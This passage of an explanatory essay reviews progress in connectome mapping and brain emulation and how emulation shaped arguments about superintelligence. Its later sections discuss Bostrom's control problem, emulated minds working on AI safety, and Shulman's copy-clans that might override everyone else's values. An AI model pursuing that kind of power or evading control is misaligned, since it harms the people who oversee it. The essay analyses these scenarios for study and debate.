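In 2008 the only complete connectome belonged to *C. elegans*. Three later maps show how far connectome mapping has advanced. *Neuronal wiring diagram of an adult brain* (Dorkenwald, Matsliah and colleagues, 2024) mapped the brain of a female fruit fly. *Functional connectomics spanning multiple areas of mouse visual cortex* (Bae, Baptiste and colleagues, 2025) presented the MICrONS dataset, which covers about a cubic millimetre of one mouse's brain. *Sexual dimorphism in the complete connectome of the Drosophila male central nervous system* (Berg, Beckett and colleagues), released as a preprint in 2025 and published in a journal in September 2026, mapped a male fly's brain and nerve cord, the insect counterpart of a spinal cord.

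| Map | Published | Neurons | Synapses | Volume |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Female fly brain | 2024 | 139,255 | 54.5 million between those neurons | 0.0175 mm³, counting only the synapse-rich tissue |
| Mouse visual cortex | 2025 | About 120,000, among more than 200,000 cells | 523 million | 1.3 × 0.87 × 0.82 mm, or 0.93 mm³ |
| Male fly nervous system | 2026 | 166,691 | 312 million receiving sites | 0.082 mm³ |

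The synapse counts are not directly comparable, because a single release site in a fly usually contacts several receiving cells and the teams counted differently. Calling a wiring map "complete" also needs qualifying. Berg and colleagues traced essentially every neuron they could, but only 40 per cent of the connections they detected have a checked neuron at both ends. In the mouse sample, people have checked only a small fraction of the cells. In a similar volume of human cortex, they have fully checked 104 of about 16,000 identified neurons.

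The MRC Laboratory of Molecular Biology's *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system* (2026) calls the male fly connectome the largest of any whole brain to date. The Transmitter's *Local circuit loops within body control fly behavior, new 'embodied' connectome reveals* reports that another team published a map of a fly's entire nervous system in *Nature* on 8 June 2026 and traced how it interacts with the rest of the body. Nobody has yet mapped a whole mammalian brain at this resolution, and the mouse sample is only about 0.2 per cent of a mouse brain.

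Imaging is much slower than the 2008 plan required. The plan called for a thousand microscopes, each imaging a billion voxels a second. For the MICrONS project, five automated electron microscopes ran for about six months, averaging nearly 20 million voxels a second each. Sandberg and Bostrom expected a thousand-beam microscope within ten years, but none exists, and the best-known commercial multi-beam microscope has 91 beams. A thousand microscopes like those used for MICrONS could image a mouse brain in a little over a year. They would take almost 4,000 years to image a human brain at full resolution, compared with 35 years in the 2008 calculation.

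Tracing the neurons has gone far better. At the 2008 rate of one to two hours per cubic micrometre, tracing the male fly's nervous system would have taken at least 82 million hours. Instead, software did most of the tracing, and people spent 44 person-years correcting it. At 2,000 working hours a year, that cut human labour roughly a thousandfold, so Sandberg and Bostrom were right to be relaxed about automation. Their storage figure has also held up. They cited a billion terabytes for a human brain, and the two editions of the 2025 review give 1 to 2.8 billion before compression, which has shrunk some datasets up to 128-fold.

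The cost of mapping a neuron has fallen from an estimated $16,500 for the original worm map to about $100 in recent work on zebrafish larvae. At that price, mapping a mouse's 70 million neurons would cost $7 billion. The project's short summary, *State of Brain Emulation 2025* (2025), uses budgets of $1 billion for a mouse connectome and $100 billion for a human one, which imply about $14 and a little over $1 per neuron. It projects costs approaching $1 per neuron by 2030. Human neurons are much larger and harder to follow than those of fish larvae, so extrapolating the price per neuron from fish larvae to humans is risky.

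### Flies and worms in software

Philip Shiu and colleagues soon turned the fly connectome into a working model. *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing* (2024) describes a level 4 simulation of almost the whole brain, with about 140,000 integrate-and-fire neurons and 50 million connections. Every neuron has the same electrical properties. The number of synapses between two cells sets the strength of their connection, and a prediction of which transmitter the sending cell uses determines whether it excites or inhibits. The neurons are silent until the experimenter activates some of them.

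In the model, stimulating the sugar-sensing neurons activates the motor neurons that extend the fly's proboscis, the mouthpart it feeds with. Stimulating touch-sensitive neurons in the antennae activates the circuit for grooming them. About nine in ten of the predictions that Shiu's team could compare with experiments were correct. This is good evidence that wiring carries information about function, since nobody had fitted each neuron to recordings. But the predictions mostly concern which cells respond to a stimulus and which cells a behaviour requires, so they do not show that the model's activity matches a fly's from moment to moment.

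In March 2026 Eon Systems, a company in which Shiu holds equity, released a video of this model controlling a virtual fly that walks to food, stops to clean itself and eats. According to the Carboncopies Foundation's *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded*, the company's chief executive seemed to confirm on social media that it had uploaded a fruit fly. The company's technical account, Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), is much more modest. It describes a loop that repeats every 15 milliseconds:

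1. Events in the virtual world, such as a leg touching sugar, activate the matching sensory neurons.
2. The brain model calculates its response.
3. A few output neurons set simple commands, such as how fast to walk and which way to turn.
4. Separate controllers convert the commands into movements of a simulated body with 87 joints, and the movements change what the fly senses.

Those controllers had learned to walk by imitating real flies before anyone connected the brain model to them. Eon's engineers set by hand how strongly each output neuron affects the body, and they use only a few of the more than 1,000 neurons that carry commands down from a fly's brain. A second published model supplies the visual activity shown in the video, but Eon calls this input "somewhat 'decorative'" because it hardly affects behaviour. The system largely lacks plasticity, learning and hormonal changes. Eon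 also warns against treating the result as proof that structure alone can recover a fly's full range of behaviour.

Carboncopies argues that the connectome merely switches on routines built into the body, and that a random signal fed into such a body could also produce what looks like fly behaviour. *The digital sphinx*, a paper from the University of Washington, tested a related idea by connecting a simulated worm's nervous system to a fly's body through trainable networks. After training, the hybrid walked. Convincing walking is therefore poor evidence that the simulated brain is the right one. The paper's reviewers agreed with this warning but faulted the experiment for not testing random wiring in place of the worm's. One noted that a worm's nervous system produces rhythms that could help with walking. The experiment also differs from Eon's fly, for which Eon set the links between brain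 and body by hand instead of training them.

A better test would examine the model's internal activity. One example, raised in *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet*, is whether Eon's model shows the head-direction signal, a patch of activity that moves around a ring of neurons as a fly turns. The model also has no nerve cord, according to the same article. The male connectome now provides the wiring for one, so later versions could replace some of the borrowed controllers with the fly's own circuits.

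On the 2008 scale, the fly clearly meets criterion 1b, a complete scan. It only partly meets criterion 2, because the databases have an entry for every traced neuron but don't list each neuron type's ion channels, receptors and responses. Shiu's model partly supports the case for criterion 3 because it reproduces some activity of a working brain, but the network is silent without stimulation and so has no sleep or waking state. Eon's body doesn't strengthen that case. Neither system comes close to criterion 4, which requires the species' full range of behaviour and learning. No one has reported the test of retained learning for criterion 5.

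The worm milestone also remains unmet. OpenWorm, a volunteer project begun in 2011, has a simulated worm that crawls, but the released version sends signals only from the neurons to the body. Its developers still aim to add learning and navigation by smell or temperature. BAAIWorm (2024) sends signals both ways and reproduces the zigzag path of a worm moving towards food. Both teams had to work with sparse measurements of the neurons. The best recordings from freely moving worms cover about 150 of the roughly 300 neurons, less than twice a second. Simeon and colleagues (2024) instead trained neural networks on recordings from 284 worms. These networks can predict neural activity for up to about 20 seconds, but they have no body and do not try to reproduce the biological causes of that activity.

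### What wiring leaves out

Researchers have had the wiring diagram, or connectome, of the roundworm C. elegans since 1986 but still cannot emulate the worm from it. This is the main technical argument against relying on a connectome. The same wiring is compatible with many patterns of activity because it does not specify the strength of each synapse, the behaviour of each cell or the effects of chemicals that travel outside synapses.

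The best direct evidence comes from Randi and colleagues (2023). They used light to activate neurons in a worm's head one at a time while recording how the others responded, and measured 23,433 pairs. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, signals often flowed differently from what was expected from the anatomy, because some bypassed the synapses. Many fast effects depended on the vesicles that release neuropeptides, a large family of signalling molecules. The worm has more than 300 neuropeptides, some of which act within seconds, and other researchers have matched peptides to receptors in 461 pairs.

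Sandberg and Bostrom's 2008 table rated it only "somewhat likely" that an emulation would need signalling through the fluid between cells, and they expected undiscovered neuromodulators to cause minor trouble. The evidence from the worm counts against both ratings, because such signalling is clearly necessary there and is a large part of the difficulty of emulating it. Worms may be a special case, because few of their neurons fire spikes. Shiu's results also suggest that in some fly circuits, synapse counts and predicted transmitters already explain a good deal.

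Defenders of emulation reply that scientists can measure what a wiring diagram leaves out. One promising method is expansion microscopy, which swells tissue with a gel until an ordinary light microscope can resolve synapses. Because swelling preserves molecular labels, one scan could record both the wiring and the receptors. The method has reached an effective resolution of about 20 nanometres in mouse cortex, fine enough for dense tracing. It comes close to doing what Sandberg and Bostrom hoped array tomography would do.

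Recordings of neural activity from the same animal can supply more information. Bae and colleagues recorded about 75,000 neurons in their mouse while it watched videos, before cutting up the tissue. Another team has recorded more than 70,000 neurons in a single zebrafish larva and is reconstructing that fish's connectome. If a rule for predicting a neuron's behaviour from its structure and molecules works in small animals, researchers could apply it to mammals, whose brains are too large to record in full.

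Nobody has found such a rule yet, and passive recording may not be enough to find it. When two neurons fire together, either may be driving the other, or a third may be driving both, so several models can fit the same data. Experiments like Randi's distinguish these possibilities by intervening, which is practical in a transparent worm but much harder in a mouse. The criticism doesn't rule out emulation, but it does show that a scan of structure alone, which is all that can be obtained from a preserved brain, is useful only if someone first learns from living animals how to interpret it.

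### The bottleneck and the dates

Sandberg and Bostrom expected computing power and scanning budgets to be the limits, but the 2025 review identifies the limit as a shortage of good experimental data. The review estimates that a mouse-scale model of simple neurons needs at most about 10¹⁶ FLOPS, less than a hundredth of LineShine's speed, but nobody has the measurements to put in it. Money is still part of the problem, since the review counts fewer than 500 people worldwide working directly on brain emulation. But a larger scanning budget would not by itself reveal how a synapse behaves, and the 2008 report had called working that out the hardest step.

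The computers needed for emulation will already exist when the data arrives. *Whole Brain Emulation: A Roadmap* warned that in this situation, progress could jump suddenly from emulating simple animals to emulating humans. Scanning would still slow such a jump, because a human brain has about 3,000 times the volume of a mouse's.

The project's summary suggests that emulations of animals with fewer than a million neurons could arrive within the decade, for the low hundreds of millions of dollars. The summary is also a pitch to funders and lists projects for each budget. Sandberg had revised his own dates in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development* (2014) by running many random combinations of assumptions about hardware, scanning and neuroscience. Of the runs in which emulation arrived, a quarter had a human emulation by 2047, half by 2059 and three quarters by 2074.

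Neuroscientists surveyed by Ariel Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues for *What are memories made of?* (2025) were less optimistic. About 70 per cent of the 312 respondents agreed that connections and synaptic strengths are the main store of long-term memory, but the median respondent gave only a 40 per cent chance that a preserved brain's structure would be enough for an emulation, even in theory. Their median dates for a successful emulation were 2045 for *C. elegans*, 2065 for a mouse and 2125 for a human. Sandberg's model had given a one-in-four chance of a human emulation by 2047.

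## How did it shape arguments about superintelligence?

In 2008, emulation looked easier to plan than artificial intelligence. Sandberg and Bostrom wrote that it "appears to have a well-defined goal", whereas AI researchers had no clear measure of how far they were from success. An emulation project could count neurons, microscopes and FLOPS, but nobody knew how many more discoveries AI needed to reach general intelligence.

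Sandberg and Bostrom warned that AI might overtake emulation. Human-level AI would not rule emulation out, but it would remove some of the scientific and economic reasons for pursuing it. Each field might also speed up the other. Powerful AI could accelerate neuroscience, and an efficient simulation of the cortex's circuits and learning rules might serve as a general learning system for AI. Much of the later debate grew out of these remarks, which fill one short paragraph.

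Sandberg and Bostrom's warning that emulation might arrive suddenly also bears on who would control it. If the last obstacle is slow computers or too few microscopes, governments and investors could largely decide the date through funding. If it is instead a gap in neuroscience, such as the field's current shortage of data, money alone can't close it, and society would have little time to prepare once someone did.

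### Bostrom's path to superintelligence

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom describes five ways that machines or people might come to outperform the best human minds across many general domains. Emulation is one, alongside AI, biological enhancement, brain–computer interfaces, and better networks and organisations. His account of emulation relies heavily on the 2008 report. He reprints its table of required capabilities, adapts its diagram of milestones and repeats its mid-century estimate, warning that it is very uncertain.

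Bostrom set a lower standard of success, however, requiring only that an emulation do intellectual work. It might be a faithful copy of a person, a distorted copy with the person's skills but some inhuman dispositions, or a generic brain that has to learn like an infant. He expected the first emulations to be of the less faithful kinds. An emulation could meet the report's criterion 6a (filling a human job) without meeting criterion 5 (reproducing an individual).

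Bostrom thought emulation would probably give clearer warning than AI because it depends on visible machinery. In 2014 he was confident that emulation would not arrive within about fifteen years, while an unexpected insight in AI could come at any time. He allowed that emulation could still cause surprise, since a model with subtly wrong neurons might behave like a brain in a seizure and then wake up when someone corrected the last error.

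AI researchers were less interested in emulation. In a survey that Bostrom ran with the philosopher Vincent Müller, 46 per cent of respondents from conferences on artificial general intelligence chose it as one of the approaches likely to contribute most to human-level AI. According to *Superintelligence Reading Group 3*, none of the respondents from a list of top AI authors did.

### Thinking faster

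Bostrom's simplest example of superintelligence is an emulation on fast hardware. He calls it a speed superintelligence because it has the abilities of a human intellect but works much faster. With a millionfold speed-up, he writes, it could do a millennium of intellectual work in one working day. This is correct, since a thousand years is about 8.8 million hours, which the speed-up reduces to 8.8 hours. At ten thousand times human speed, a five-hour afternoon would give it 5.7 years, enough to write a doctoral thesis. Bostrom also imagines such a mind watching a dropped teacup fall for several hours, but a fall of one metre takes 0.45 seconds, which would seem like about 75 minutes at that speed.

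Running an emulation faster requires proportionally more processing power. At ten thousand times human speed, the corrected level 4 demand of 10¹⁹ FLOPS becomes 10²³, or about 45,000 times the speed of LineShine, the fastest machine on the TOP500 list. The computers must also be closer together. Sandberg and Bostrom calculated that the fastest axons carry a signal across the brain in about a millisecond, so the machines running a real-time emulation can be at most 300 kilometres apart, the distance light travels in that time. A ten-thousandfold speed-up reduces the limit to 30 metres, and a millionfold speed-up to 30 centimetres.

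A faster mind isn't necessarily a better one. Bostrom uses "quality superintelligence" for a mind that surpasses humans roughly as humans surpass chimpanzees. Chimpanzees that thought faster would still lack complex language, and some problems may similarly defeat a human mind however long it works. Faster thinking also doesn't speed up physical experiments. An emulation running at ten thousand times human speed would wait over 800 subjective years for a cell culture that takes a month to grow. Bostrom answers that a speed superintelligence could eventually design the other kinds, and would do so much sooner than humans could.

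### Hanson's economy of copies

Robin Hanson's 1994 essay *If Uploads Come First* was his first account of what would happen to an economy that could copy its workers. Sandberg and Bostrom cite it as a reason to take emulation seriously, and Hanson welcomed their report as a summary of what he considered the most likely route to artificial intelligence. His book *The Age of Em* (2016) draws on the report for the claim that emulations, which he calls "ems", are feasible within about a century.

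Hanson's argument applies ordinary supply and demand. Suppose an emulated engineer earns $50 an hour, and the hardware and power for another copy cost $10 an hour. Whoever makes the copy gains $40 an hour, so firms keep copying until competition drives the wage down towards $10. As hardware gets cheaper, the wage falls further. This would happen even if most engineers refused to take part, because employers need only a few excellent ones who agree. He expects most emulations to be copies of about a thousand people or fewer.

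The same mechanism produces very fast growth. Today, factories can build machines faster than the population can grow, so each extra machine adds less because there are too few workers to use it. Once factories can also make workers, that limit disappears, and the economy can grow about as fast as it can reproduce its equipment. Hanson suggests the economy might double every month or so, which would make it about 4,000 times larger in a year. Biological humans would lose their jobs, but those who owned shares or land could become very rich.

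Governments might try to protect wages by limiting the number of copies of emulations. Hanson argues that they would need to enforce the limit almost worldwide, because any place that allowed copying would soon outgrow the others.

A more serious objection is that AI might take the jobs before emulations exist. Hanson answered with an informal survey, asking experienced AI researchers how far their own subfields had moved towards human-level ability in the previous twenty years. They typically said 5 to 10 per cent. At that rate, AI would take two to four centuries to reach human level, which leaves ample time for emulation to come first. This was a reasonable use of the evidence he had, but AI has since advanced far faster than those answers implied. His economic reasoning may still apply to other workers that can be copied, including AI systems, but his case that emulated people will be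 the first such workers is now weak.

### Should emulation come first?

Others hoped that emulation would make the arrival of AI safer. Bostrom uses the term "control problem" for the difficulty of getting a superintelligence to do what its makers intend. If nobody can solve it for AI, copying a mind that already has human motives is an attractive alternative. People also have long experience of what human minds can and cannot do, and progress would be relatively easy to follow because it would involve building scanners and testing animal emulations.

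Emulations might then help make AI safe. Bostrom imagines a project that is six months ahead of its rivals and runs patient, safety-minded emulations at 100,000 times human speed. They would have 50,000 subjective years to work on the control problem before a competitor caught up. In the talk *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, based on joint work with Carl Shulman, Salamon also treated emulation as a possible aid to building safe AI, but warned that a world of emulations would not be a stable end state. In *The Technological Landscape Affecting Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), Eth argued that it would be better for emulation to arrive before an AI designed from scratch, partly because emulations would be better placed than biological humans to manage the arrival of AI.

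In *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?* (2013), Peter Eckersley and Sandberg also saw advantages in emulation arriving early, because slower computers would limit the speed and number of the first emulations and make their impact more gradual. But they thought safety also depended heavily on computer security. An emulation is a file, and a thief who copied it could run it, alter it and restore an earlier version whenever it refused to cooperate. Emulation looks comparatively safe if owners can protect their computers, but it could destabilise relations between states if attackers can easily steal computing time.

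Copying emulations creates a danger even if none are stolen. Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, argued that competition would favour groups of related emulations whose members would sacrifice themselves for the group. A copy that accepts deletion when its task ends costs less than one that demands to keep running. Such groups could coordinate extremely well, which might help to solve global problems but might also let them override everyone else's values. Hanson disputes the view that a single powerful mind will soon rule the world, and in *Shulman On Superorgs* he treated Shulman's paper as support for that view. His book *The Age of Em* also describes clans of copies that trust one another, but in its scenario many clans compete.

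Bostrom doubted that emulations would reliably have good motives. Reproducing a person's values might require a more accurate model than reproducing their ability to work, so an economically useful emulation could still be unsafe. Even a perfect copy of a decent person might change after gaining enormous power and having its brain modified.

Bostrom thought that a push for emulation might first produce "neuromorphic" AI, which borrows some of the brain's methods but would not have human motives by default. Researchers who only partly understood the brain could build it by combining what they had learned with ordinary programming. In The Conversation's *Five ways the superintelligence revolution might happen*, he wrote that emulation efforts would probably lead to such AI before they produced even a crude, distorted mind. He considered neuromorphic AI likely to be less safe than an AI designed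 from scratch, because its builders could copy mechanisms they didn't understand.

Finally, emulation would not remove the need to deal with AI. If *e* is the risk of catastrophe when emulations arrive and *a* is the risk when AI follows, the total is:

risk = *e* + (1 − *e*) × *a*

If, for illustration, going straight to AI carried a 20 per cent risk and the arrival of emulation carried 10 per cent, developing emulation first would be safer only if it reduced the later AI risk to less than about 11 per cent. Bostrom thought emulations would reduce that risk but could not say whether by enough. He concluded that promoting emulation makes most sense for someone who is very pessimistic about controlling AI, is not too worried about neuromorphic AI or a second transition, and expects the two technologies to arrive at similar times.

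He also questioned whether emulation would bring slower change than AI. *Superintelligence 27*, a set of notes for a reading group on the book, suggests that emulation could cause the faster transition because there is an unusual reason to expect abrupt progress in emulation. That reason is presumably the sudden jump that the 2008 report described.

### The debate in 2026

AI has moved well ahead of brain emulation. AI systems already do skilled work such as programming, while nobody has emulated a worm. Some advocates still see a role for emulation. Foresight Institute's *Advancing safe AI neurotech BCI and WBE for AI alignment* presents it as a way to learn enough about human nature to align AI with human values. But emulated people could help during the arrival of superhuman AI only if they existed by then and could do useful work at a tolerable price.

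The price of hardware is a serious obstacle. Providing the 1 to 3 petabytes of memory that Zanichelli and colleagues estimated would take 12,500 to 37,500 H100s, widely used Nvidia AI chips with 80 gigabytes each. At $2 per chip per hour, one emulation would cost $25,000 to $75,000 an hour, compared with perhaps $200 for a senior human professional. Hanson's copying mechanism cannot start until an hour of an emulation's work costs less than a human charges. For an emulation running at human speed, hardware would have to become 125 to 375 times cheaper. If prices fell tenfold every 6.5 years, the rate at which supercomputer speed per dollar has improved since 2008, this would take about 14 to 17 years.

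Such an emulation also couldn't run much faster than a person. The chips must exchange results after every 0.1 milliseconds of simulated time, which at ten thousand times human speed leaves them only 10 nanoseconds per step. Current chips and connections might manage about five times human speed, though a 2024 simulation of 86 billion simplified neurons on 14,000 chips took about two minutes for each second of activity. At five times human speed, Bostrom's six-month lead yields two and a half years of thought rather than 50,000.

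Better methods could change these figures. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith estimated in 2020 that 10¹⁵ FLOPS is probably enough to match the brain's performance on tasks, given the right software. A spiking model would need ten thousand times as much. Engineers might also train an ordinary neural network to imitate an emulation, then run that instead, using less computing power. The imitation might reproduce a few seconds of behaviour well, but nobody knows whether it would preserve a person's judgement over months. The reason for using an emulation was that people could trust that judgement.

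Learning makes the problem harder because a model with fixed synapses might react normally for seconds or minutes but could not form lasting memories or reason at length. Small errors in the rules for synaptic change could be as harmful as a drug that alters mood or memory. An emulation meant to supervise AI would therefore need to match its original much more closely than one that merely did a job. It would also have to be more trustworthy than either an AI that its developers can inspect and retrain or a human expert working with AI tools.

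Emulation could still matter if governments halted the development of more powerful AI for several years. The halt would have to last long enough for researchers to build emulations and for the emulations to do something useful. If AI development continues at anything like its present pace, emulations will probably come too late to influence it.

Some writers on AI safety argue that emulation research does more harm than good. They accept that a faithful human emulation might be very valuable, but they expect researchers to understand many parts of the brain long before they can reproduce all of it. AI companies could use each partial result immediately. Researchers would also be tempted to fill the gaps in a model with machine learning, and it is easier to train a system to be capable than to make it work as a human mind does. A secret project might avoid leaks in principle, but it would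 have to isolate a very large group of scientists for many years.

One reply is that neuroscience has contributed little to recent AI progress, so extra spending on emulation would bring advanced AI forward only slightly. By one rough estimate, $100 million would bring it forward by about a day. Defenders of the harm argument answer that past experience is a poor guide because brain science has not yet produced the dangerous results. Another reply is that some kinds of brain research are less risky than others. Steven Byrnes, who studies the safety of brain-like AI, argued in 2023 that connectomics, the mapping of the brain's wiring, could reduce risk by helping to explain human social instincts. A wiring map alone also reveals less about how the brain learns than a working model of plasticity would. The harm argument is therefore stronger against research into learning rules than against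 mapping, although a faithful emulation needs both.

Brain emulation research becomes both less dangerous and less promising as AI gets further ahead of it. AI companies have less to gain from the brain's methods when their own already work, and emulations have less time to make AI safer.

AI may bring emulation much closer. It already does most neuron tracing, and more capable systems could design experiments, find better neuron models and run laboratories. But some steps would remain slow. Neurons grown in a dish take one to three months to mature, and because scanning destroys the brain, a careful project would test the whole process on a mouse before a human. Scanning a human brain in one year could require about 16,000 microscopes, even with much faster optics than those in today's expansion microscopes. With superhuman AI and about $10 billion for equipment, the work might take six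 months if everything went right the first time, but it would more likely take over a year.

Bostrom expected mature AI to make emulation obsolete for every purpose except preserving individual human minds. Such AI would probably do most intellectual work better and more cheaply than an emulated person.
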